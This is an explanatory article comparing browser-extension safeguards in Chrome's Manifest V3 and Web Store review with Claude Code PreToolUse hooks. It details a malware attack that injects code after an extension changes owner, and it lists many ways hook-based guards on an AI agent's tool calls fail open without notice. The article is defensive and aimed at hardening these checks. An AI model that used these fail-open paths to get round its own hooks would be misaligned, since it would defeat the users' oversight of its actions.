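An extension that only supplies blocking rules doesn't need access to the user's browsing data, so it has none to leak. This benefits people who use blockers from honest developers.

Google also reported that 42% of malicious extensions since January 2018 had used webRequest. That number is hard to interpret because Google did not give the share for harmless extensions or separate the extensions that blocked requests from those that only observed them. V3 still lets extensions observe requests if they have the right permissions, as Google's Simeon Vincent wrote in a post excerpted in PortSwigger's *Plans to tweak webRequest API could see popular privacy extensions fail*, so it does little to hinder extensions built to spy on requests. In a separate sample of 517 malicious V2 extensions, Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024) found in *Work-in-Progress*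 that 85 used webRequest and only 35 used its blocking permission.

Google did not let developers choose between the two methods because, it said in 2019, the vast majority of them pick capability over security when they have the choice.

As for speed, a V2 blocker needs a process that runs all the time, and Chrome has to package every request and send it to that process. According to the Chromium Blog, this coordination usually adds more overhead than the extension's own calculations. Blocker developers replied that their extensions were already fast. Lukic and Papadopoulos cite earlier measurements by Borgolte and Feamster, who found that V2 blockers did not significantly slow the browser. The speed argument therefore looks weaker than the privacy argument for popular blockers.

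### The objections

#### Less expressive rules

Under V2, blocker developers could write code for new types of filter, but under V3 they can use only the conditions that Google has built into the rule language. One complaint was that a rule could not depend on which site the user had open in the tab. Google has since added more conditions, including some based on a server's response, but each addition requires a new Chrome release, just as additions to PodSecurityPolicy required a new Kubernetes release.

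#### Slower updates

Filter lists need constant repair. In *How ad blocking is done*, the ad-blocker developer AdGuard counted about 500 new filter tasks a week. A V2 blocker could download a corrected list at any time, but static rules under V3 arrive with a new version of the extension, which normally has to pass store review.

Google responded with dynamic rules, which an extension can add without a new version. In May 2024 it also began to let updates skip review if they changed only eligible rules (Dunk, 2024, *PSA*). These changes answer much of the objection, but not every blocker takes full advantage of them. In a 2025 post in a forum thread about Lukic and Papadopoulos's study, TinFoilHat wrote that uBlock Origin Lite, the V3 counterpart of uBlock Origin, updated its filter lists only when the extension itself updated, and that it dropped many filters in conversion.

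AdGuard had called V3 a threat, but its chief technology officer, Andrey Meshkov, later said he was confident that ad blockers could handle the change. Google included his statement in *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3*.

#### Google's interest in advertising

Google makes much of its money from advertising, and it also decides what ad blockers can do in Chrome. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2019 that the Manifest V3 plan would not really help security, and in 2021 called it "deceitful and threatening". Google had already said that weakening ad blockers was "absolutely not the goal". Outsiders can't determine Google's motive, because its internal decisions are not public.

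The conflict of interest matters even if Google's motives were good, because a vendor's built-in control enforces the vendor's policy. Chrome's own ad filter, introduced in 2018, acts only on sites that repeatedly break the standards of the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry group. By January 2019 it had filtered ads on fewer than 1% of the sites Google had reviewed. People who want to block all ads need a third-party extension or a different browser. Firefox kept the old interface, and Brave applies the community's filter lists in the browser itself, according to *Agentic AI* (2026).

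### Organisations keep the old power

Chrome still lets Manifest V3 extensions use blocking webRequest if an administrator installs them by policy, according to Google's *Replace blocking web request listeners*. Andersen (2025) asked in *Hard deadline for webRequestBlocking (Manifest V2 logic) in Enterprise/Education Policy?* when this exception would end. He develops a security extension for Danish schools and was advising municipalities that relied on the old method. Oliver Dunk of Google replied that there were no plans to remove the exception.

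Google's reason is that organisations often connect Chrome closely to their other software and have administrators whose job is to understand the setup. A school can therefore run its own code on every request its pupils make. A person who installs the same extension from the store in the usual way can't do this, however well they understand the risk.

### Did ad blockers get worse?

Lukic and Papadopoulos compared the V2 and V3 versions of four popular blockers: Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin. Starting in May 2025, they used automated Chrome browsers to visit the homepages of 924 websites that carry ads. One browser ran without a blocker, while the others ran alongside it with different blocker versions. They repeated the visits five times and counted the ads and trackers each blocker removed.

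The V2 versions blocked an average of 1.46 ads per site and the V3 versions 1.42, a difference that chance could easily explain. The V3 versions blocked more trackers, 16.3 per site against 14.5. This gain came from Stands and Adblock Plus, while AdGuard and uBlock Origin performed about the same in both versions. However, two people who compared a sample of screenshots found that V3 blockers left empty boxes where ads had been in about a fifth of cases, while V2 blockers never did.

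These results are strong evidence against the prediction that V3 would cripple ad blocking on ordinary sites. They are weaker evidence about slower updates, because the researchers did not measure how long each blocker took to respond when a site changed its ads. The study also used default settings, and one participant in the forum thread wanted a comparison with more filter lists turned on. Rule limits might matter more on obscure sites, which depend on rarely used filters. The researchers found no difference between the versions on a smaller sample of 185 sites, some ranked in the millions by popularity, but they say a full test would need many more such sites.

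### Did malicious extensions stop working?

Pantelaios and Kapravelos wrote a program to convert their 517 malicious V2 extensions to V3. They then ran the converted extensions in an automated browser, using recorded web traffic so that nothing reached a real server. They counted an extension as still active if it tried to contact an address on a list of known malicious, advertising or tracking domains.

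After conversion, 154 of the extensions (29.8%) were still active. The number rose to 290 (56.1%) when the researchers changed the extensions to use a V3 feature that lets web pages load some of an extension's files. In these versions, a file inside the extension inserts a script into the web page, and the page loads the attacker's code from outside. The ban on remote code does not stop this, because the code runs as part of the page.

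The other 227 extensions don't show that V3 stops 44% of attacks, because the converter could not handle every extension and a criminal could fix by hand what it broke. Some malicious extensions also hide from tests, for example by waiting three days before they download anything harmful. The researchers' main claim is that V3 removed 87.8% of the functions related to malicious behaviour. That figure matches the share of the 517 extensions that used `eval`, a function that runs text as code, so it probably measures how many extensions relied on that one function.

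Attackers have since adapted. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes extensions that steal data and redirect users under V3.

### What V3 left open

Manifest V3 moved decisions about network requests into Chrome's core, but extensions can still run their own code inside the pages a user visits. With the user's permission, this code, called a content script, can read and change the text on a page and read what the user types. Many useful extensions depend on this access, including ad blockers that hide empty boxes.

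A malicious extension could use the same access to copy passwords from text fields on web pages. It would not need blocking webRequest or remote code, so neither of V3's main restrictions would affect it. The store's reviewers would have its complete code, but password managers read the same fields, so this access alone would not show that an extension is malicious.

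## The Chrome Web Store: reviewing and maintaining third-party extensions

Google's reviewers can see an extension's complete code, but they still have to spot what is wrong with it, and the developer has to maintain it afterwards. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) reports that the Chrome Web Store held nearly 200,000 active extensions in December 2025. Researchers have studied the store for years, so there is unusually good evidence on how well a vendor can manage code that other people write.

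### From submission to removal

A developer uploads a package with screenshots, a description and a statement of privacy practices, and Google reviews it. According to Google's *Check on your review status*, every item goes through automated review, and some also need manual review, especially if they request sensitive permissions. Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) describes a somewhat stricter process, in which a person looks at every extension's images, description and public policies, and Google may then examine the code more deeply. By either account, an extension can reach the store without anyone at Google reading its code.

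Google reviews new developers, new extensions, dangerous permissions and large code changes more closely, according to its *Chrome Web Store review process*. It bans obfuscated code, which is code deliberately made hard to read. Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks.

Chrome updates published extensions automatically. It checks for a new version at startup and every few hours, and installs it once the extension is idle (Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*). New versions also go through review, but users normally don't have to approve them.

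Google also reviews published extensions again from time to time, and when users report a problem. An extension can break the rules without changing at all, because the rules change. In August 2026, for instance, Google began to enforce stricter limits on data collection, which it had announced in *Chrome Web Store policy updates*. What happens next depends on how serious the violation is:

| Google finds | In the store | The developer | In users' browsers |
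|---|---|---|---|
| A minor violation | The extension stays up, typically for 7 to 30 days, and Google removes it if the developer hasn't fixed it by then | Gets a warning by email | Nothing changes during the warning period |
| A more serious violation | Google removes it immediately | Gets an email | Nothing changes at first. After several weeks Chrome disables the extension and tells the user, who can turn it back on |
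| Malware or another extreme violation | Google removes it immediately | Gets no notice of the removal, but does get an email if Google suspends the account | Chrome disables the extension and tells the user, who can't turn it back on |

Google can therefore stop a malicious extension on every computer that has it, which no user could do. But Google does not repair extensions. If one has a security flaw, the fix has to come from the developer, who may have lost interest years ago.

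### How much malware gets through

Google reported in June 2024 that less than 1% of all installs from the store that year had been found to include malware. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) reports that "security-noteworthy" extensions had over 346 million users in about three years, which seems hard to reconcile with Google's figure.

Their category covers extensions that contain malware, extensions that violate the store's policies, and well-meant extensions with vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. The researchers used ChromeStats, a service that has recorded the store's contents every day since July 2020, to collect 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware and 15,404 that it had removed for policy violations. They added 184 that earlier research had found to be vulnerable. The malware extensions had 280 million users, the policy violators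 63 million and the vulnerable extensions 3 million, counting a person once for each extension they had.

Both figures can be true. Google gave a share of installs without the total, and even a small share could be many installs. For example, 1% of a billion installs is ten million. Google's figure also covers less than half a year and includes only the malware that Google had found by then. In Hsu and colleagues' data, malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. Much of the malware that people installed in early 2024 may therefore still have been undetected in June.

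User ratings don't help to find malware. Among rated extensions, the median score was 5 out of 5 for the harmless ones and 4.997 for malware.

### Extensions that nobody updates

On 14 February 2023, the store held 124,094 extensions, and 59.5% of them had never been updated. This figure alone is little evidence about safety, because a simple extension may have been complete when it was released, and the extensions that were never updated had far fewer users on average (about 2,000, compared with 31,000 for the rest).

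The record on known flaws is more worrying. In March 2021, a research team had identified 184 extensions that a malicious web page or another extension could exploit. Nearly two years later, 116 were still in the store, and at least 78 of those had not been updated and were still vulnerable. These made up at least 42% of the original group, which the paper's abstract rounds up to half, and had more than 450,000 active users. The true number could be higher, since an update doesn't necessarily fix the flaw.

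Hsu and colleagues also scanned every extension for outdated libraries, the ready-made code that developers copy into their own programs. They found that 31.5% of extensions used at least one library version with a known vulnerability. Among extensions updated in 2022 or later, the share was still 21%. Many of these flaws may be harmless in practice because an attacker may have no way to reach the vulnerable part of the library, but the researchers did not test this. Under Manifest V3, users get a fix for a harmful flaw only if the developer releases a new version.

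This is silent rot, as defined earlier. A vulnerable extension keeps working, so its developer and users have no reason to check it. Chrome's extensions page warns about suspected malware, policy violations and extensions that their developers have withdrawn, but Google's list of these warnings doesn't include known vulnerabilities or old code. Even a well-maintained extension can stop updating if the new version requires a newer Chrome than the user has. Chrome then keeps the old version without notifying the user.

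### Copies of what Google had already removed

A central reviewer should be able to recognize extensions that resemble ones it has seen before. In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) tested whether Google does this. They collected 366,617 extensions over four years, along with the labels Google gives to those it removes. Their tool, SimExt, groups extensions by the similarity of their manifests and the browser functions they call. If Google had removed at least one member of a group, the researchers treated the whole group as infringing.

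This identified 100,957 infringing extensions. By March 2024, Google had removed 72% of them and developers had withdrawn another 11%, which left 17,021 in the store. Of all the infringing extensions, 86% were republications, which are close copies published later than a similar extension that Google removed.

However, resemblance does not prove a violation. SimExt classified 83% of test pairs correctly, and some of its groups look legitimate. One contains 878 apps for public display screens, built with Google's own tool, and 717 of them were still in the store. Most of the clear violations were also more of a nuisance than a danger, so the 86% figure mostly reflects spam. In the 65 largest groups, 83% of the extensions only put a wallpaper and a few links on the new tab page, and Google had banned mass publication of such extensions in 2021.

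It is still good evidence that Google did not systematically compare new submissions with old removals. Hsu and colleagues give a small example that doesn't depend on SimExt. Nine screenshot extensions shared an identical background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations on three different dates between January and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime.

Google also labelled extensions inconsistently. In one group of almost identical wallpaper extensions, Moreno and colleagues found that Google had labelled 822 as malware, 829 as policy violations and 899 as minor policy violations. Some of the 280 million users counted earlier as having malware may therefore have had only an unwanted wallpaper extension.

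#### The same malware in another store

Information passes even less reliably between companies. Microsoft's Edge browser can run most Chrome extensions but has its own store, and developers often publish in both. Chaudhry and colleagues started with 6,000 extensions that ChromeStats had matched across the two stores. They selected those that Google had at some point removed for malware, compared the code of the Chrome and Edge versions, and inspected the closest matches by hand.

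The study found 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, still in Microsoft's store when it ended in March 2025. On average, Google had removed the Chrome version 551 days earlier. One extension, a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users", copied their Facebook cookies to an outside server every two days. An attacker can use such cookies to get into an account without the password.

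In December 2025 the researchers reported seven malicious extensions that were still available. Microsoft confirmed and removed five of them within a day. It could evidently recognise this malware quickly once someone reported it, and Google's reasons for removing the Chrome versions were already public.

### Detectors that go out of date

With so many submissions, Google relies partly on machine learning. Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025) built three detectors for *It's not Easy* to test how well this can work. They trained them on extensions that Google had removed as malicious and on older ones that had stayed in the store. One detector used the source code, one used metadata such as permissions, file counts and descriptions, and one used both. All three were about 98% accurate in the laboratory.

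That test mixed extensions from different years, so the detectors had learned from examples of the newest malware. The researchers then removed all the 2023 malware from the training data and retrained the detectors, which still caught about 95% of the older malware but missed between 54% and 79% of the malware from 2023. The detector that relied on source code did worst. What a detector has learned gradually stops applying, a problem called concept drift, because attackers change their methods and ordinary extensions change too.

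The detectors also raised many false alarms. When the team ran them on 35,462 recent, unlabelled extensions, all three agreed that 1,131 were malicious. Google had already removed 28 of these when the team checked. The team examined 200 of the others by hand, which took from a few minutes to several hours each, and confirmed that 40 were malicious. The search was worthwhile, since these 40 had 11 million users in total, but a store that removed everything the detectors flagged would have removed many harmless extensions.

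These results suggest that Google has to keep retraining its own system, which it can do as often as it likes. They don't measure that system, which is secret. Commercial scanners were no substitute. VirusTotal, which combines more than 70 of them, flagged only 293 of the 7,140 extensions that Google had already identified as malicious.

### Extensions that switch off a website's protection

An extension can also weaken security without being malicious. A website can send a page with security headers, which tell the browser what to forbid. The Content-Security-Policy header can list where the page may load scripts from, so that the browser blocks a script inserted by an attacker. The X-Frame-Options header stops other sites from displaying the page inside their own. Without it, an attacker could lay a bank's page invisibly over a game, so that a user who tries to click "Play" in the game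 instead clicks "Transfer" on the bank's page.

The website sets these rules and the browser enforces them, but an extension with the right permissions can delete them before they take effect. In *Helping or Hindering?*, Agarwal (2022) measured how often this happens. He took three snapshots of the store between June 2020 and January 2022 and selected the extensions with permission to change headers. He then ran them on popular websites and on the sites named in their code, and compared the headers before and after.

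In total, 1,129 extensions changed at least one security-related header. Not all of them did harm; NoScript, for instance, adds stricter rules to block scripts. But 205 extensions removed the whole Content-Security-Policy header from at least one site, and those that removed X-Frame-Options had more than five million installs.

Developers often removed the headers for an understandable reason, such as to show a page inside their own tool. A recruiting extension with over 30,000 users removed both headers on several major websites, even while idle. An extension that gave websites a dark background removed X-Frame-Options on every website for more than 500,000 users. None of the popular extensions that did this mentioned it in their store descriptions, and the pages looked unchanged. One developer stopped after Agarwal got in touch, saying the change had been unintentional.

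Extensions of this kind break the tighten-only rule because they allow what the website had configured the browser to block. The practice continued under Manifest V3, where Agarwal found extensions that had replaced their old code with declarative rules for modifying headers. Chrome limits the number of these "unsafe" rules, but this helps little because a single rule can remove a header from every site.

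### A sale, then an update

Even a perfect review covers only the version reviewed. An extension's owner can later sell it, and the buyer gets its ratings, its users and the ability to send those users new code. Popular extensions can sell for five- or six-figure prices, according to the technology site Chipp.in. An attacker can get the same access without buying the extension by taking over the developer's account.

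The Hacker News (2026) describes what happened to QuickLens, an extension with 7,000 users that searched the screen with Google Lens. Its developer put it up for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. On 1 February 2026 the store listing showed a new owner, and on 17 February an update went out that kept the original features and added an attack:

1. The extension removed security headers, X-Frame-Options among them, from every response the browser received. This disabled protections that would have restrained the code that came next.
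2. Every five minutes it asked an outside server for JavaScript and saved the answer in the browser.
3. On every page the user opened, it inserted an invisible image of one pixel, with the saved JavaScript as the instruction to run once the image had loaded.

The malicious code was never in the package, so a reviewer would have found only a function that creates images. Manifest V3 forbids running code from outside the package, but the ban works only if somebody recognises the trick. John Tuckner of Annex Security published an analysis, and QuickLens was no longer in the store by the time The Hacker News covered the case in March, so the attack had gone on for six weeks at most before it became public. ShotBird, a second extension from the same developer, had also changed hands and turned malicious. When the article appeared, it was still in the store with a "Featured" badge, which Google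 gave to extensions that met its quality standards. Google is ending the badge programme in 2026.

Six weeks is short for malware in the store, which Moreno and colleagues calculated stays up for a median of 282 days. But extensions update automatically, so most of the 7,000 users probably had the new version within days without doing anything.

Browsers do not tell users when an extension changes owner. An extension called Under New Management tries to warn them by watching for changes to the developer details on the store page. Such a warning would be easy to build into Chrome, but most of the alerts would be false alarms. Chaudhry and colleagues found that 20% of malicious Chrome extensions had changed their developer name, against 11% of all extensions. Because malware is rare, only 235 of the 23,033 extensions with a changed name were malicious, or about one in a hundred. A change of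 owner is therefore a better reason for Google to re-examine the code than for users to be alarmed.

### What one reviewer can check for everyone

Some questions about an extension have the same answer for every user, such as whether it sends passwords to a stranger, contains a library with a known flaw, deletes security headers, or copies something that Google removed last month. It makes sense for one reviewer to answer these once. If 7,000 people each spent an hour on the code of QuickLens, that would take more than three years of full-time work, and most of them would still miss the trick with the image. Agarwal published his software so that stores could add it to their reviews, and comparing extensions with earlier removals would need no help from users.

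Central review can also cause delays. All submissions wait in the same queue, so an urgent security fix can be held up by less important ones. Monthly registrations of new developers more than doubled in a year, partly because AI has made extensions easier to write (Mihajlija, 2026, *What's new in web extensions*). A surge in submissions lengthened review times for many publishers (Bay, 2026, *Chrome Web Store updates*). Google says it has since brought review times back to normal. It also introduced a default limit of two extensions per publisher, which developers can ask to raise.

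Other questions about an extension have answers that depend on the user. A grammar checker, for example, has to read what its user types. A reviewer can confirm that it needs this permission and uses it as described, but a law firm with confidential files can't accept that access, though a student may. Only the user knows whether an extension is still worth having. Google advises people to remove extensions they no longer use, compare the permissions with the stated purpose, and limit the sites on which an extension can work.

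Employers have stronger tools. An administrator can install an extension that staff cannot remove, pin it to a particular version, or have Chrome fetch it from the company's own server instead of the store. A company that had pinned QuickLens to its January version would have avoided the attack but also missed any later security fixes, so someone has to examine each new version and decide when to update. Teams that pin their coding agents' plugins have to do the same.

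## Claude Code hooks: checks that users write as scripts

To add a Claude Code hook, a user writes a script and names it in a settings file. No store, outside publisher or review queue is involved. A Kubernetes cluster usually has administrators who look after its webhooks, but a Claude Code hook may be a short script that one developer wrote and then forgot about.

### How a hook decides on a tool call

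Claude Code can run hooks at more than thirty kinds of event, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. The most important one for safety is `PreToolUse`, which occurs after the model has written a tool call and before the call runs. The reference demonstrates it with `block-rm.sh`, a script that refuses shell commands containing `rm -rf`. Shortened and with new comments, it looks like this:

```bash
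COMMAND=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')   # extract the shell command from the input

if echo "$COMMAND" | grep -q 'rm -rf'    # search it for the dangerous text
then
  ...                                    # print a "deny" decision
else
  exit 0                                 # raise no objection
fi
```

The script relies on `jq`, a small program that extracts values from JSON, a common text format for structured data. It also uses `grep`, which searches text. Suppose the model asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`:

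1. Claude Code finds the hooks that the user has registered for `PreToolUse`.
2. It compares each hook's matcher with the name of the tool. The matcher here is `Bash`, the name of the shell tool, so the hook applies.
3. It checks the optional `if` filter, which can also depend on the tool's input. The filter `Bash(rm *)` matches, so Claude Code starts the script. For `npm test`, it would have skipped the script to save time.
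4. It sends the script a JSON description of the call through standard input, the channel from which a program reads its data. The description includes the tool's name, the full command and the current folder.
5. The script extracts the command, finds `rm -rf` in it, and prints a JSON object with the decision `deny` and a reason.
6. Claude Code refuses the call and passes the reason to the model, which can then try something else.

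If Claude Code can't work out which commands a line of shell code would run, it starts the script regardless of the filter. Most hooks are scripts, but a hook can also be a web service or a prompt that Claude Code sends to a second model.

### Exit codes, crashes and timeouts

Every program returns a number when it finishes, called its exit code. Claude Code combines this number with whatever the script printed. By default most failures let the call continue, but since version 2.1.295, released in autumn 2026, a user can add `onFailure: "block"` to a hook:

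| What the script does | By default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with 0 and prints nothing | The call continues | The call continues |
| Exits with 0 and prints a valid decision | The decision applies | The decision applies |
| Exits with 2 | Claude Code refuses the call, even if the script printed an approval | The same |
| Exits with another code and prints nothing | The call continues, and the user gets an error notice | Claude Code refuses the call |
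| Exits with another code and prints a valid decision | The decision applies | Claude Code refuses the call |
| Exits with 0 and prints malformed JSON | The call continues, and the user gets an error notice | Claude Code refuses the call |
| Doesn't start | The call continues, and the user gets an error notice | Claude Code refuses the call |
| Exceeds its time limit | The call continues | Claude Code refuses the call |

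A call that continues isn't yet approved. It goes on to the permission rules, which may still refuse it or require a prompt.

The exit codes are easy to get wrong. Programs conventionally return 1 to report a failure, so a developer might end a guard script with `exit 1` and expect it to block the call. Instead, Claude Code shows an error and lets the call continue. Similarly, a web service that returns 403, the usual code for "forbidden", does not block the call by default, because Claude Code looks for refusals in successful responses.

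If a script hangs, Claude Code holds up the call until the time limit, ten minutes by default, and then lets it through. Kubernetes waits ten seconds for a webhook and then, by default, refuses the request. Letting the call through is reasonable for hooks that format code or send notifications, since a broken formatter shouldn't stop all work, but it is a poor default for hooks meant to block unsafe calls.

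By contrast, a hook in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents into other software, blocks the tool call if it exceeds its time limit. When these hooks fail in other ways, the action still goes through, but on 3 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) extended the `onFailure: "block"` option to them.

### Hooks and permission rules

Claude Code runs all matching hooks in parallel, waits for them to finish, and applies the most restrictive decision. A decision to block therefore overrides approvals from other hooks and any allow rules, and it applies even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

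For users who want to block only a few shell commands, Anthropic suggests allowing all of them and registering a hook that rejects those few. This avoids many prompts, but it makes the hook the user's only check on the commands they want to block. If the hook fails open, the allow rule approves the command without a prompt.

A hook's approval carries less weight. Claude Code still evaluates the deny and ask rules, so the result depends on which rule matches:

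- If a deny rule matches, Claude Code refuses the call.
- If an ask rule matches, it asks the user.
- If neither matches, the hook's approval normally saves the user a prompt.

This is the tighten-only rule in practice. Its exception for mods, which applies on some machines, also covers calls that a hook has blocked.

Hooks can also rewrite a call before it runs, and Claude Code then applies the rules to the new version. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) reports that version 2.1.110, in April 2026, fixed a bug in which Claude Code did not check calls against the deny rules after they were rewritten by hooks that answer permission prompts. If two hooks rewrite the same call, Claude Code doesn't guarantee which version runs.

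#### Who can switch hooks off

A user can turn off all hooks with the setting `disableAllHooks`. No setting turns off a single hook while keeping it in the file, so someone who uses this setting to disable a slow formatter also disables the guard on `rm`. A project's settings file can override the user's choice, whether to turn hooks back on or to turn them off.

Users can't disable hooks that an administrator puts in managed settings, and the administrator can also block almost all other hooks. A developer's own guard scripts then stop running, but the `/hooks` menu, which lists the active hooks, shows why.

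### The same call on a machine without `jq`

A team can keep `block-rm.sh` and its settings in the project's repository, so that every colleague who downloads the project gets both. They don't get `jq`, which each person has to install. On a machine without it, the call from the earlier example goes differently:

1. The matcher and the filter match as before, and Claude Code starts the script.
2. The shell can't find `jq`. It prints "command not found" to standard error, the channel for error messages, and moves on to the next line, because Bash scripts don't stop at an error unless their author asks for that.
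3. The variable `COMMAND` is now empty. `grep` looks for `rm -rf` in an empty line and finds nothing.
4. The script takes the `else` branch and exits with 0.
5. Claude Code treats this as a success. It writes the error message to its debug log, which is off by default, and shows the user nothing.

The permission rules then determine what happens to `/tmp/build`. A user who approves commands by hand still gets a prompt, but if the user has allowed all shell commands, the folder is deleted.

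`onFailure: "block"` doesn't help here because it applies when a script fails, and this script exits with 0. The reference tells readers to install `jq` before they try its examples. A second example there, which blocks with exit code 2, has the same weakness. The Windows version of `block-rm.sh` avoids this problem by using PowerShell's built-in JSON reader.

#### A version that fails closed

The script below refuses the call if it can't read the command:

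```bash
#!/bin/bash
COMMAND=$(jq -er '.tool_input.command')

if [ $? -ne 0 ] || [ -z "$COMMAND" ]; then
  echo "block-rm: could not read the command" >&2
  exit 2
fi

if [[ "$COMMAND" == *"rm -rf"* ]]; then
  echo "block-rm: destructive command" >&2
  exit 2
fi

exit 0
```

The first test catches a missing `jq`, malformed input and an empty command. The `-e` option makes `jq` report an error when the requested field doesn't exist. The second test uses Bash's own text matching instead of `grep`, so the script depends on one fewer program. Both refusals use exit code 2, which works even if the script's printed output is garbled.

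The script can't protect against its own absence. If the file is missing or hangs, only the settings can make Claude Code refuse the call:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Bash",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "onFailure": "block",
        "timeout": 10,
        "if": "Bash(rm *)",
        "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/block-rm.sh",
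        "args": []
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

On a machine without `jq`, this version blocks every `rm` command, even one that deletes a single temporary file. This is a nuisance, but the user can see the cause in the message and fix it in a minute. The `if` filter limits the disruption, since most other commands never start the script. Versions of Claude Code older than 2.1.295 don't have the `onFailure` option, so the same settings file can fail closed on one machine and open on another.

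### A hook that always reports success

The missing `jq` is an accident, but some scripts discard their errors by design. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code now has mods, and my own machine has no doorman*, describes a 92-line hook that runs four editorial checks on his blog articles each time Claude Code writes to a file. It ends with this line:

```javascript
main().catch(() => {}).finally(() => process.exit(0));
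```

The empty `catch` discards any error, and `process.exit(0)` then reports success. Claude Code therefore receives the same exit code whether the check crashes, finds an invented number, or finds nothing wrong. The script prints any problem it finds to standard error, but Claude Code doesn't pass standard error to the model when a hook exits with 0.

Developers may write such a line so that a bug in the check can't interrupt their work. In Claude Code, a crashed hook doesn't interrupt anything by default, so the line only removes the error notice.

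Vonk is considering rebuilding the hook as a mod, which could report failures properly, but an ordinary hook could do so too. If it exited with code 2 when it found a problem, Claude Code would give its message to the model, which could then correct the article. The hook couldn't prevent the faulty text from being saved, because it runs after the write.

### How a working hook stops working

Hooks can silently stop working as intended when users move files or change machines, or when Anthropic adds tools or changes how matching works. Anthropic has fixed several of these problems for all users, but at least one fix disabled existing hooks.

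#### Missing files and lost permissions

A hook stops running if somebody moves the script, mistypes its path or copies the project in a way that strips its execute permission, the file attribute that lets the system run it as a program. Claude Code displays an error notice each time, but users may miss it during an unattended run or stop reading it if it appears many times a day. Setting `onFailure: "block"` solves this problem.

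On Windows, a failed `PreToolUse` hook script can block the call by default if Claude Code doesn't find Git Bash, the shell that comes with Git for Windows. If somebody later installs Git for Windows, even for an unrelated reason, the same failure lets the call through. Setting `onFailure` explicitly gives the same behaviour in both cases.

#### Tools that the matcher doesn't cover

A matcher made up of ordinary letters must match the tool's name exactly, including capitals. If Anthropic renames or removes a tool, a hook that names it stops running. Anthropic's documentation describes a startup warning for this problem in deny rules, but not in hooks.

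New tools cause the same problem. A hook for `Bash` covered the usual way to run shell commands until Anthropic added a PowerShell tool, which it was rolling out on Windows in April 2026. On Windows machines without Git Bash, Claude Code doesn't offer the `Bash` tool, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs there. To cover both tools, the user has to change the matcher to `Bash|PowerShell`.

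Claude Code's Monitor tool runs a shell command in the background and watches its output. Since version 2.1.314, hooks for `Bash` also run on Monitor's shell commands, so users don't have to edit their existing hooks to cover them.

A bug fix in June 2026 had the opposite effect and stopped some hooks from running. These hooks covered tools from MCP servers, which are outside programs that offer tools to an agent. Before the fix, a matcher with a hyphen, such as `mcp__brave-search`, accidentally matched any name that contained it, and so covered every tool from the Brave Search server. Version 2.1.195 made such matchers exact, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.195*. No tool is named exactly `mcp__brave-search`, so a hook with that matcher no longer runs. To cover all the server's tools, the user now has to write `mcp__brave-search__.*`. The release notes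 give the new form, and *Major Updates in Claude Code v2.1.194–v2.1.196* (Ishikawa, 2026) warns that the change could affect existing configurations, but this only helps people who read release notes.

#### Sessions that never load the hook

Claude Code loads a project's hooks only from the `.claude` folder in the directory where the session runs. If a developer starts a session in the subfolder `packages/api`, the hooks in the project's main folder don't run. Before version 2.1.246, if a user moved a running session to another project, that project's hooks didn't load until the user resumed the session.

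Cloud sessions run on a different machine and don't read the user's personal settings file, so a hook that a developer keeps there protects only local sessions. Putting the hook in the project's repository makes it available in the cloud, but it can still fail there. Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026) reports that since early December 2026 cloud sessions can load plugins from a repository, but a plugin's hook fails if it refers to files outside the plugin's own folder. This failure can block shell commands, so users will probably notice it quickly.

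Hooks can also come with skills, which are packages of instructions that the model loads when it needs them. Claude Code limits the skills from each source to 1,024 hooks per session. Few users will reach this limit. A skill that exceeds it still runs, but without any of its hooks, and the explanation appears only in the debug log.

#### Settings files that Claude Code can't read

Settings files have to be valid JSON, which allows neither comments nor a comma after the last item in a list. One misplaced comma can therefore disable every hook in the file. Until version 2.1.101 in April 2026, Claude Code also ignored an entire valid file, including any permission rules, if it didn't recognise one hook event, such as a misspelt name. It now skips only that event's hooks.

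Two related bugs lasted longer in the VS Code extension. Usage and error banners could replace the warning about a broken settings file, so a user might never see it. On macOS and Windows, an interrupted save could also empty the user's settings file, leaving no hooks in it to report an error. Version 2.1.335 fixed both bugs in early December 2026.

#### Refusals that get lost

Sometimes the script runs and decides correctly, but Claude Code doesn't receive the decision. Anthropic describes two examples:

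- Some shells run the user's startup file before the script. If that file prints a greeting, the script's output no longer begins with JSON. Claude Code then treats everything as plain text and ignores the refusal.
- If the author puts the field `permissionDecision` at the wrong level of the JSON object, Claude Code ignores the field.

In both cases the script exits with 0 and the user sees no error. A change to a startup file can therefore break a working hook unnoticed. Exit code 2 avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on printed text.

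A script can also check for the wrong text. On Windows, Claude Code passes file paths with backslashes, so a script that looks for `/src/` never finds it and lets every edit through.

Hook failures can affect logs as well as safety checks. Claude Code used to stop session-end hooks after 1.5 seconds, even if the user had set a longer limit, which could cut off a script that was still saving a log. It now respects longer limits of up to 60 seconds. On 6 November 2026, it also began running the hooks that follow a tool call when the user interrupts the turn before the call finishes. Earlier logs may lack these interrupted calls.

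### What hooks do well

A hook can enforce rules that permission rules can't express, such as the earlier rule against deleting a release that a customer still uses. It can read the release name from the command, query the customer database and refuse the deletion if any customer still has that version.

For simple checks, a hook adds needless risk. A permission rule that denies `rm -rf` doesn't need `jq` or a script, and Anthropic's engineers maintain the code that enforces it. Anthropic advises using permission rules rather than hooks for a hard allow or deny, because a hook's `if` filter is only a best-effort match. It makes sense to write the permission rule first and add a hook for whatever the rule can't cover.

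Hooks also run whether or not the model remembers an instruction. An ordinary script gives the same answer every time for the same input and environment, and its author can test it. A hook that uses a second model to judge the call is more flexible but loses this advantage.

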